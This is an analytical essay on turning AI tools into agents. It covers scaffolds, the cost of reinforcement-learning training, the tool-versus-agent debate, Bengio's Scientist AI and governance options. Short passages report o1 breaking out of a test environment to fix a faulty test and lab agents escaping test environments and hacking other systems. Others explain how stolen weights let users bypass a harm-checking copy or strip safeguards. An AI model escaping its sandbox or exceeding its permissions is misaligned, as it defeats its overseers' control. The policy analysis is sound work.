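A short loop makes a good agent only if the model inside it is already good at acting. The SWE-agent developers credited companies' training for the success of their small scaffold. If they were right, much of an agent's ability to act is in the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that ability without having to build it.

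### The agent programs of 2023

Programmers were writing agent loops before developers trained models to work in them. In the spring of 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, both built on OpenAI's GPT models. AutoGPT took a goal from the user and let the model choose commands, such as searching the web or saving a file. BabyAGI kept a to-do list and looped indefinitely, asking the model to do the top task, add new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list.

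Both programs drew huge attention but mostly disappointed on long tasks. They repeated steps they had already taken, lost track of the goal, or kept adding tasks without finishing any. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, AutoGPT with GPT-4 answered 14 percent of the easiest questions that year, 0.4 percent of the middle group, which typically need five to ten steps, and none of the hardest. GPT-4 without the loop answered 9 percent of the easiest and 2.6 percent of the middle group, so the loop seems to have hurt performance on the longer questions.

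Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose that a model takes each step correctly with probability p and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ:

95 percent per step, 10 steps: 0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent

95 percent per step, 50 steps: 0.95^50 ≈ 8 percent

99 percent per step, 50 steps: 0.99^50 ≈ 61 percent

Real agents can detect a mistake and go back, so the formula underestimates how often a model that checks its work succeeds. It describes the programs of 2023 better, because GPT-4 often failed to detect that it was stuck.

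Later models succeed in loops no more sophisticated than AutoGPT. mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 53 to 93 percent as newer models replaced older ones. But the newer models differ in many ways, including size and pretraining data, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from training them to act. Measuring that requires an experiment in which only that training changes.

### One model, before and after

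*DeepSWE* (2025) describes such an experiment by Together AI and a research group called Agentica. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 4,500 real software problems. The scaffold stayed the same throughout. It had four tools, for running commands, searching, editing files and submitting the finished repair.

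The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They did not show the model how to fix the software. They scored each attempt 1 if the repaired software passed its tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the training method compared each attempt with the other seven. If r is an attempt's own score, its adjustment depends on

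advantage = r − (average score of the other seven attempts)

Suppose two of the eight succeed. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, which makes its steps more likely. Each failure has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 = −2/7, which makes its steps less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

This kind of training can therefore only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^8, where p is now the chance of solving the problem in one attempt. That chance is 88 percent when p is 23 percent, but only 8 percent when p is 1 percent, in which case most of the computing is wasted.

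Qwen3-32B solved 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified before training and 42 percent after 200 training rounds of 512 attempts each. The headline figure of 59 percent isn't due to training alone, because it comes from making 16 attempts at every problem and using other programs to pick the best one.

The model also began to test its repairs on unusual inputs and to look for the project's existing tests, to make sure it hadn't broken something else. It wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when working out the cause of a fault, but only 100 to 200 when running a script. An engineer could write instructions for these habits into a scaffold, but this model learned them from training with a score of 1 or 0.

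A gain of 19 points is larger than most of the differences between working scaffolds that researchers have measured. But it comes from one model in one field, and Qwen3-32B could already act to some degree, since it started at 23 percent. Alibaba had trained it to follow instructions and to reason at length before answering. When Together AI and Agentica trained the model with extended reasoning switched off, it improved little.

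### Cheap runs and failed ones

The training used 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six days:

64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 chip-hours

At the rents of $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu used, this would cost $14,000 to $28,000. Two later studies trained smaller Qwen models on software tasks with comparable or far less computing. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used older Nvidia chips, and *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used eight recent AMD chips. The table applies the same rents to all three, although the AMD chips probably cost more per hour and the older Nvidia chips less.

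| Study | Weights in the model | Chip-hours per run | Rent per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSWE* | 32 billion | 9,216 | $14,000–28,000 |
| *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* | 14 billion | 9,216–12,288 | $14,000–37,000 |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 9 billion | 168–401 | $250–1,200 |

These figures cover single runs, but successful training usually comes after several failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that the same kind of software task "defeated us". Its team had a 14-billion-weight model and only about 280 training problems, while DeepSWE had 4,500. Together AI got little improvement from two other collections of problems, partly because the model often failed every attempt. It also tried first training the model to imitate recordings of Anthropic's Claude, but 100 rounds of reinforcement learning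 after that brought no further improvement.

Much of the difficulty is ordinary engineering. Each attempt needs its own sealed-off copy of a software project, with the right versions of everything installed, and the training runs hundreds of attempts at once. Together AI and Agentica overloaded the program that managed these copies until it crashed, and they had to rebuild it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* also calls supplying these environments a major challenge. The expertise may therefore be scarcer than the chips. However, the DeepSWE team published its data, code and training records, so other teams can avoid some of the same mistakes.

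Imitation has since become a workable shortcut for training models to act. For *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), Together AI collected recordings of agents at work, kept those whose repairs passed the tests, and trained Qwen3-32B to reproduce them. The model reached 59.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Together AI released the recordings, so other developers can use them to train a model to act without running any practice environments or obtaining the weights of a model that already has the skill.

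The ability to act can also be a by-product of other training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model on software problems in an "agentless" set-up, where a fixed procedure prompts the model for each part of the repair and the model never decides what to do next. The model also got better at solving such problems as an agent. A developer who trained a model only to answer questions about code might therefore end up with a better agent than intended. Nor would the results reliably show which kind of training a model had received.

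### The cost beside pretraining

DeepSWE's training was tiny compared with the pretraining it built on. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so the 32.8-billion-weight model would have needed

6 × 32.8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 operations

An H100 running at 35 percent utilisation would take about 5.7 million hours to do that much computation. Pretraining therefore used roughly 600 times as much computation as the training that raised the model's score from 23 to 42 percent.

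The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published its own figures for a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Its technical report lists 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training run, nearly all of it pretraining. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the company gave the cost of turning the base version of V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In both documents, DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

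| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| First reasoning model, R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1, all three stages | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1 cost about 5 percent as much as training the model it started from. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. R1 practised mainly on mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers, so this was the cost of teaching it to reason. Teaching it to act would have cost more, although DeepSWE suggests that the added cost can be small for a model that already reasons well.

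Frontier developers soon spent far more than this. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and beyond. Six months later, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale", including training in tool use. If half of the estimated $600 million cost of Grok 4 was for reinforcement learning, xAI spent about $300 million on it, a thousand times as much as R1's cost.

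The share of spending that developers now devote to reinforcement learning is uncertain, because the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic don't separate the stages of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning for other purposes, such as improving models' mathematics and making their conversation more polite, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it is practice at acting.

So the cost depends on how good an agent the developer wants. A few tens of thousands of dollars can noticeably improve a mid-sized model at one kind of work, while a general agent at the frontier may cost hundreds of millions. In the nuclear comparison, this spending is part of producing the fissile material, because it produces better weights.

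### Three starting points

How far a model is from being an agent depends on what its developer has already done to it.

A developer may train a general model to act but sell it as a tool, such as a chat service that only returns text. The missing part is then the scaffold's loop, which a programmer can write in a day. A user without a programmer could do the scaffold's job by hand, copying each command from the chat window into a computer and pasting back the result. Making the agent reliable enough for a business would take longer, as it would with any model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for this kind of use and refuse it, but it can't stop someone who has a copy of the weights.

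A general model that nobody has trained to act is further from being a working agent. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a scaffold can give even a purely pretrained language model a goal. The scaffold writes the goal into the text, and the model continues the text as a person with that goal might. With a model of GPT-4's ability, this would probably produce something like AutoGPT, which works for a few steps and then becomes unreliable.

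DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to do better. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, close to the size of Qwen3-32B, so training it to repair software might take about as much computing as DeepSWE did. Adding the two stages gives

reasoning, then acting: $294,000 + $28,000 = $322,000

This assumes that everything works the first time. In the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of research computing. If failed and exploratory runs were as common here, the total would be

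$322,000 ÷ 0.226 ≈ $1.4 million

$322,000 ÷ 0.096 ≈ $3.4 million

The project would also need a skilled team for some months, and it would produce an agent for one kind of work. A team that closely followed published recipes could spend less. A model much larger than V3, or an agent that had to handle many kinds of work, would cost more.

Few people would have a reason to pay for this training. Developers now routinely train their general models to use tools, including open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, so someone who had a model without it could download one that was already trained. The estimate would matter more if developers stopped training models to act and the existing trained models became obsolete.

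Running a narrow model, such as a protein-structure predictor, in a loop would give it almost no ability to act. The predictor takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns the protein's three-dimensional shape. It can't read a goal, write a command or interpret an error message. More training of the same kind would only make it better at predicting shapes.

A programmer could still build a search around the predictor that proposes thousands of sequences, predicts the shape of each and keeps the ones closest to a target. The search would be goal-directed in a limited sense, but it could only propose and rank sequences. To get an agent that plans experiments or orders materials, the programmer would have to add a general model and let it call the predictor as one of its tools. The ability to act would then come entirely from the general model. So turning a narrow model into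 an agent is as hard as obtaining a general model, which at present takes a free download and a server to run it on.

Narrow systems can be agents if developers build them that way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. They think narrow agents could be safe to operate if their limited abilities make a loss of control sufficiently unlikely, but they still see some risk because several narrow systems might collude.

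### The argument over tools and agents

Long before these experiments, writers on AI safety disagreed about whether a powerful AI could remain a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed the question with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, in an exchange that GiveWell published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky imagined an AI that worked like Google Maps and would predict the results of every possible action and report the best one to the user. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to make this system act by adding a main loop. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because he was unsure whether a program that could only send data over the internet would accomplish as much as a well-funded person.

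Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, turned the idea into a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that it neglected the distinction between tools and agents. In his account, the two differ only in their last step:

```
tool:   find the action with the best predicted result
        show it to the user

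agent:  find the action with the best predicted result
        carry it out
```

He thought programmers could keep the steps separate in nearly all software, and that an AI in "tool mode" would be extremely useful and much safer. He had told Tallinn that it was "neither easy nor tempting" to let Google Maps drive the car.

If the tool and the agent differ only in the last line, the scaffold is the whole difference between them, because Karnofsky's imagined tool already does the hard part, which is planning. It predicts what every action would lead to and picks the best before anyone decides whether to carry it out. Language models developed differently. GPT-4 could write a plausible plan, but it was poor at choosing the next step after something had gone wrong, and developers had to train its successors to do that. Tallinn was right that the loop was trivial, but the model of 2023 wasn't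 the predictor that he and Karnofsky had in mind.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued that a planning tool and an agent would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside, since both need a model of the world and a way to search for plans. He also disputed Karnofsky's view that software normally makes suggestions and waits. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and a factory robot does the work itself instead of flashing lights on a bracelet to tell a worker how to move. He thought most software works this way, but people overlook it because it doesn't consult them.

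The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the case for agents in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic. A person who has to approve each action slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time and the machine's part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

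1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

However large k gets, this can't exceed 1 ÷ h. In Gwern's example of automated share trading, a human who causes half the delay limits any future improvement to a factor of two. Human checking can also stop being useful. When people and chess programs competed as teams, the human at first improved the program's choices, but by about 2007 was increasingly the one who made the losing mistake.

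In the other part of the essay, on intelligence, Gwern argues that a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that can't. An agent can also always choose only to answer, so in principle it never has to be worse than a tool.

The economic argument has held up well, since customers wanted agents and AI companies built them. But removing the human is worthwhile only if the time saved outweighs the additional mistakes.

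The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. R1 answers hard questions better than its base model because it practised on problems and learned from the results, as Gwern would have expected. Yet about 95 percent of the computing used to train it went into predicting text that people had written, with no actions involved. xAI's statement about Grok 4 suggests that training at the frontier has since moved closer to Gwern's view.

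Some writers now think training itself is eroding the distinction. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven and more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. The transfer from answering to acting that *Nemotron-Cascade 2* found gives some support to this view, but it concerns skill, and a model that acts well when asked won't necessarily start acting unasked. The o1 case is a single incident, and the model was working on a task it had been given.

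### Scientist AI

A group led by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposes building a very capable AI that is designed to remain a tool. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would answer each question with a probability and keep no memory of earlier questions.

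They describe three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes in the world to others). They think the most dangerous kinds of agent need all three. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could do nothing except report probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why their proposed system shouldn't become an agent by accident. Its training would reward accurate probabilities and never involve acting on the real world. It would also favour short theories, halving a theory's initial probability for each additional bit of description. A theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal would start out 2^10, or 1,024, times less likely than the same theory without the goal. Bengio and colleagues say that this needs more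 research, and their proposal is a plan with no experiments on a finished system.

They are plain about deliberate conversion. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have external scaffolding carry out the answers, and add each new observation to the next question. The scaffold would then supply the memory, the goal and the actions that the designers had left out. In symbols, the loop could choose the action

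a that maximises P(goal | a, everything observed so far)

where P is the probability that Scientist AI reports. With 100 candidate actions in each of 50 rounds, this takes 5,000 questions. It is almost exactly the main loop that Tallinn described in 2011.

So a model that nobody has trained to act could still be very close to an agent, if it predicts the consequences of actions well enough. Turning a language model without that training into an agent is estimated to cost a million dollars or more because the model is weak at planning. A successful Scientist AI wouldn't have that weakness, and as it became a better scientist, its lack of training to act would offer less protection against a user who wanted an agent. Something would still have to propose candidate actions, but an ordinary language model could do that.

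Bengio and colleagues' main technical defence is a second copy of the system, which estimates whether an answer could cause harm and withholds it if the probability is too high. This works while the operator controls the computers, but someone who stole the weights could run the first copy without the second. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures aren't enough and also call for security around the system, legislation and international treaties.

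Training a Scientist AI from scratch would take years, so the short-term plan is to adapt an existing frontier model to judge whether other systems' actions are safe. The difficulty is that this model would already have been trained by its developer, and today that usually includes training to act.

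## What would rules that permit AI tools but restrict agents have to control?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, but its inspectors mainly keep account of uranium and plutonium and spend little time looking for weapons. A law that permitted AI tools and restricted agents would also need something that officials could measure, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

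### Why inspectors follow the material

Treaty members without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The Office of Technology Assessment described these as a system of accounting, containment and surveillance, with regular visits to declared sites. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of each material in kilograms and designs its checks to detect the diversion of that much. The treaty's rule on equipment also depends on the material, since a member may export machinery designed for processing nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if the material that passes through it is under safeguards. Inspectors can't track bomb designs in a similar way, because nobody can weigh knowledge or take it back.

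It also helps that most power reactors run on uranium far below weapons grade, and that an instrument can tell the two apart. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned that many of the commercial plants that enrich reactor fuel could, if reconfigured, make enough weapons uranium for hundreds of bombs a year. Starting from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium would also more than double a plant's capacity to make weapons uranium.

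A treaty member can lawfully build up a stock of weapons-usable material, withdraw from the treaty, and declare that the safeguards no longer apply. Safeguards mostly provide warning, and the value of that warning depends on how long the remaining work takes. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed a year or more to make the uranium for one bomb. A general model that its developer has trained to act but sells as a tool lacks only the loop that would make it an agent. Writing that loop takes about a day, so a company could have agents the day after an inspector confirmed that it ran only tools.

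### Is there a civilian grade of AI?

Klyman and Piliero argued in 2024 that AI has no equivalent of the line between civilian and military nuclear programmes, because "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes business emails in bulk could just as easily write disinformation.

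The paper describes reprocessing plutonium as a step with no peaceful purpose, but several countries have reprocessed spent fuel to recover plutonium for civilian use. Its point about AI still holds, because reactor fuel needs more enrichment before it can go into a bomb, while the drug-design system needs no change to be dangerous if misused.

However, Klyman and Piliero's argument concerns harmful uses, and a law against agents would have a different purpose. A terrorist can get help from a tool just by asking it questions. The reason to single out agents is that they may do harm that nobody ordered, or act too fast for anyone to supervise. Such a law needs to distinguish advising from acting, which is not the distinction Klyman and Piliero looked for.

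Limits on training or capability might create a line between tools and agents that the technology doesn't supply. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes such limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would regulate a system more strictly the more of these properties it has, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are strong in all three. He would also cap computing at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it.

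Most of these rules would not apply to a narrow model, such as a protein-structure predictor. Such a model is probably AI's closest equivalent to reactor fuel, because it is useful but far from being an agent. A general chat model is much closer to being one, since the same weights can serve as a tool for one customer and an agent for another. There is therefore a technical distinction between narrow and general models, but hardly any between general tools and general agents.

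Aguirre's caps don't separate tools from agents either. The cap on running a model is very high, as a comparison with the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 shows:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The caps would limit future systems but leave today's agents legal, so the rules about autonomy would have to restrict agents. A model with a trillion weights can work as an agent on eight chips. The training cap is twice the computing power used to train Grok 4, whose training already included practice in using tools.

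### Five possible objects of control

| Object | What a rule would measure | Does it separate tools from agents? | Who could evade the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number, location and owner | No | Smugglers, states that make their own chips, anyone who needs only a few |
| Training runs | Arithmetic operations | No | Developers who under-report, split up a run or imitate another model |
| Weights | Who holds copies, and what the model can do | Partly | Anyone who already has a copy |
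| Training to act | Practice tasks, recordings of agents, training code | Roughly | Small teams with a few dozen chips |
| Scaffold or deployment | What the system does without a person's approval | Yes | Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware |

Officials can measure chips and the size of training runs fairly easily, but they can't tell from either whether a model acts as an agent. To find out, they would have to examine what the model was trained to do and the software built around it (its scaffold), which are much easier to hide.

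### Chips

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each member state would regulate large training runs at home, and a new international agency would certify that those rules met a common standard. States without a certificate couldn't import the most advanced chips. Belfield would start by giving every chip an identity number in a registry, then add random audits and, later, controls built into the hardware. Ansari found in April 2026 that international schemes of this kind were still concepts or in early negotiations.

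The threat of losing imports is strongest against countries that can't make their own chips, which includes most countries but not China. Belfield also concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms became significantly more efficient or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

Export officials can't tell whether a shipment of chips will run tools or agents. Some researchers would therefore have the chip enforce the rule. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose chips that stop at a fixed number of operations, need a licence to keep running, or restrict which models their owners can deploy. This hardware is years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to become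 widespread enough:

1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years at the earliest

4 + 4 = 8 years at the latest

Even a chip that ran only approved models couldn't enforce a ban on agents. The scaffold can run on any computer, and the AI chip only does the model's arithmetic, which is the same whether a person reads the model's reply or a program carries it out.

### Training runs

The European Union's AI Act already bases some duties on the amount of computation used in training. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether the models are used in chat services or agents.

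The Act has had teeth only recently. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a full year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion:

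4 × $17 billion × 0.03 ≈ $2 billion

The Commission still depends on developers to report how much computing they used. Ansari finds that no major jurisdiction can independently check these figures or detect developers that avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between providers or training on another model's answers. The United States revoked its own reporting rule in January 2025.

Cloud companies could help, because they know how many chips each customer uses and how much power the chips draw. In one set of tests, software working from such records identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. That sounds better than it is when most jobs are innocent. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are secret training runs, and that the software is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions:

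secret runs found: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

About five in every six alarms would be false. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the software against developers who disguise their work.

To keep the threshold from going out of date, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators revise it whenever a new model reaches a given test score with less computing than before. The EU can do something similar, because the Commission may change the threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. But following efficiency downwards would soon bring in a great many developers. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then after three years the threshold would be

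10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations

A run of that size costs about $440,000 at the low price used earlier for Grok 4, compared with $12 million for one at today's threshold. The Commission would therefore be supervising start-ups and university laboratories.

### Weights

Rules on weights can cover how securely a developer stores them, who may hold a copy, or what a model may be able to do. Belfield wants developers to tell the government how they protect their weights. He cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Better security doesn't restrict access to weights that companies choose to publish.

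The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes much further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain had a bill with the same aim. The sponsors' short summary of the US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better abilities across many fields. A company that breaks the law could lose its right to exist, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

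The phrase about easy modification covers adding a scaffold, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by selling the model without one. Test results can also depend heavily on the scaffold, so a regulator who tested a model only with a poor scaffold might approve something far more capable than the results suggested.

The bill also bans systems short of superintelligence if they have a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six of these traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own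 functions. The bill makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits.

This line separates more dangerous abilities from less dangerous ones, largely regardless of whether a system acts. A program that only answers questions could deceive someone or help design a weapon, so the bill would forbid some tools. It could allow an agent that pays invoices if its model had none of the traits, but the general models that make good agents probably have at least one.

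Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The objection looks sound based on the wording that Reason quotes. Casar has said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and has expressed hope for medical breakthroughs, but narrow medical models might be most of what the bill would still allow. The ban also covers possession, so it would presumably apply to people who had downloaded a capable open-weight model.

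The bill hadn't become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes for some Republican support in the next Congress.

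### Training to act

The most direct way to keep models as tools would be to stop developers from training them to act. None of these proposals contains such a rule in so many words. Inspectors would have to look for practice environments, recordings of agents at work and rewards for completed tasks, because the computing involved can be very small. DeepSWE's training took 9,216 chip-hours:

9,216 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 operations

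That is almost 900 times less than the EU's threshold.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce limits on work of this size. Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012. The paper builds on a draft treaty that Scher wrote with colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would restrict both chips and research. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

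Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to overtake the most advanced models would need more chips and would be easier to notice. This easier detection is less useful for enforcing a ban on training models to act, because a modest training run can already noticeably improve a mid-sized model.

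Most of Scher's 28 proposed measures therefore concern people and organisations. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. They could station auditors permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Other AI systems could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect the company's secrets. Inspectors could demand access at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not refuse such inspections, but no member has ever asked for one.

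The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut their collective effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though he calls that figure speculative. It also assumes that people do the research. AI systems that did it instead would be easy to copy and harder to find.

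Scher leaves open which research to ban, so a treaty could ban training models to act as agents. This ability is harder to control when it comes from training with another purpose, as it did in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. A strict ban might also have to cover training in reasoning and programming, which would make the permitted tools worse.

### Scaffolds and deployment

A rule on deployment would best serve the purpose of such a law. It could require a person to approve each payment, forbid systems from running commands on other people's computers, or make companies keep logs of what their agents do. Businesses that handle money or medical records already expect inspections, and most would comply. A company that runs models for its customers can also look for signs that someone has connected one to a loop so that it acts as an agent, but nobody can do that for a model on a private server.

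Klyman and Piliero favour limits on behaviour because they think governments can't contain the technology. They point to an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without limiting what ships either country could build. Such a rule doesn't become obsolete when the ships improve. They also cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. These precedents bind governments, which can be identified and have reputations to protect. They are less useful against a criminal with a downloaded model, although Klyman and Piliero would hold countries responsible for what their companies do.

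Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a developer's own experiments count as deployment. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. The American bill avoids this problem by covering internal as well as external deployment.

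### The model or the scaffold

The best reason to control the model is that scaffolds are so hard to control. Anyone can write one as a 100-line loop, it leaves no trace until it runs, and copies are already everywhere. Frontier models come from a few companies with enormous data centres, and much of an agent's skill is in the model's weights. A check before release applies to every scaffold that anyone later builds around the model, whereas a check after release comes too late for copies of the model that are already in circulation. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards with further training, so a developer can't rely on having trained it to refuse.

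However, a rule on models can't restrict general agents without also restricting general tools. A hospital that wants a model to summarise records needs much the same weights as someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers. The rule also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper and open models catch up. Forbidding only training to act wouldn't be enough either, because a model that predicts consequences well, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, can be turned into an agent just by running it in a loop. The danger also depends on what the agent can access, which only a rule on deployment takes into account. The same agent can do far more damage with a company's bank account than with its holiday calendar.

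Rules on deployment seem better for companies that intend to obey the law, because they cost less and don't restrict useful tools. To stop people who would ignore these rules, a government would have to prevent them from obtaining the weights of general-purpose models, even when the developer calls the model a tool.

That points to an arrangement like the long-standing American nuclear agreements that Klyman and Piliero describe, under which almost 50 countries receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. Similarly, narrow models could circulate freely, while general models stayed on the computers of licensed companies that sent customers only the answers and watched for agent loops. The companies would need much better security than Belfield found in 2024, and governments would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of general models. Governments still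 could not recall GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.
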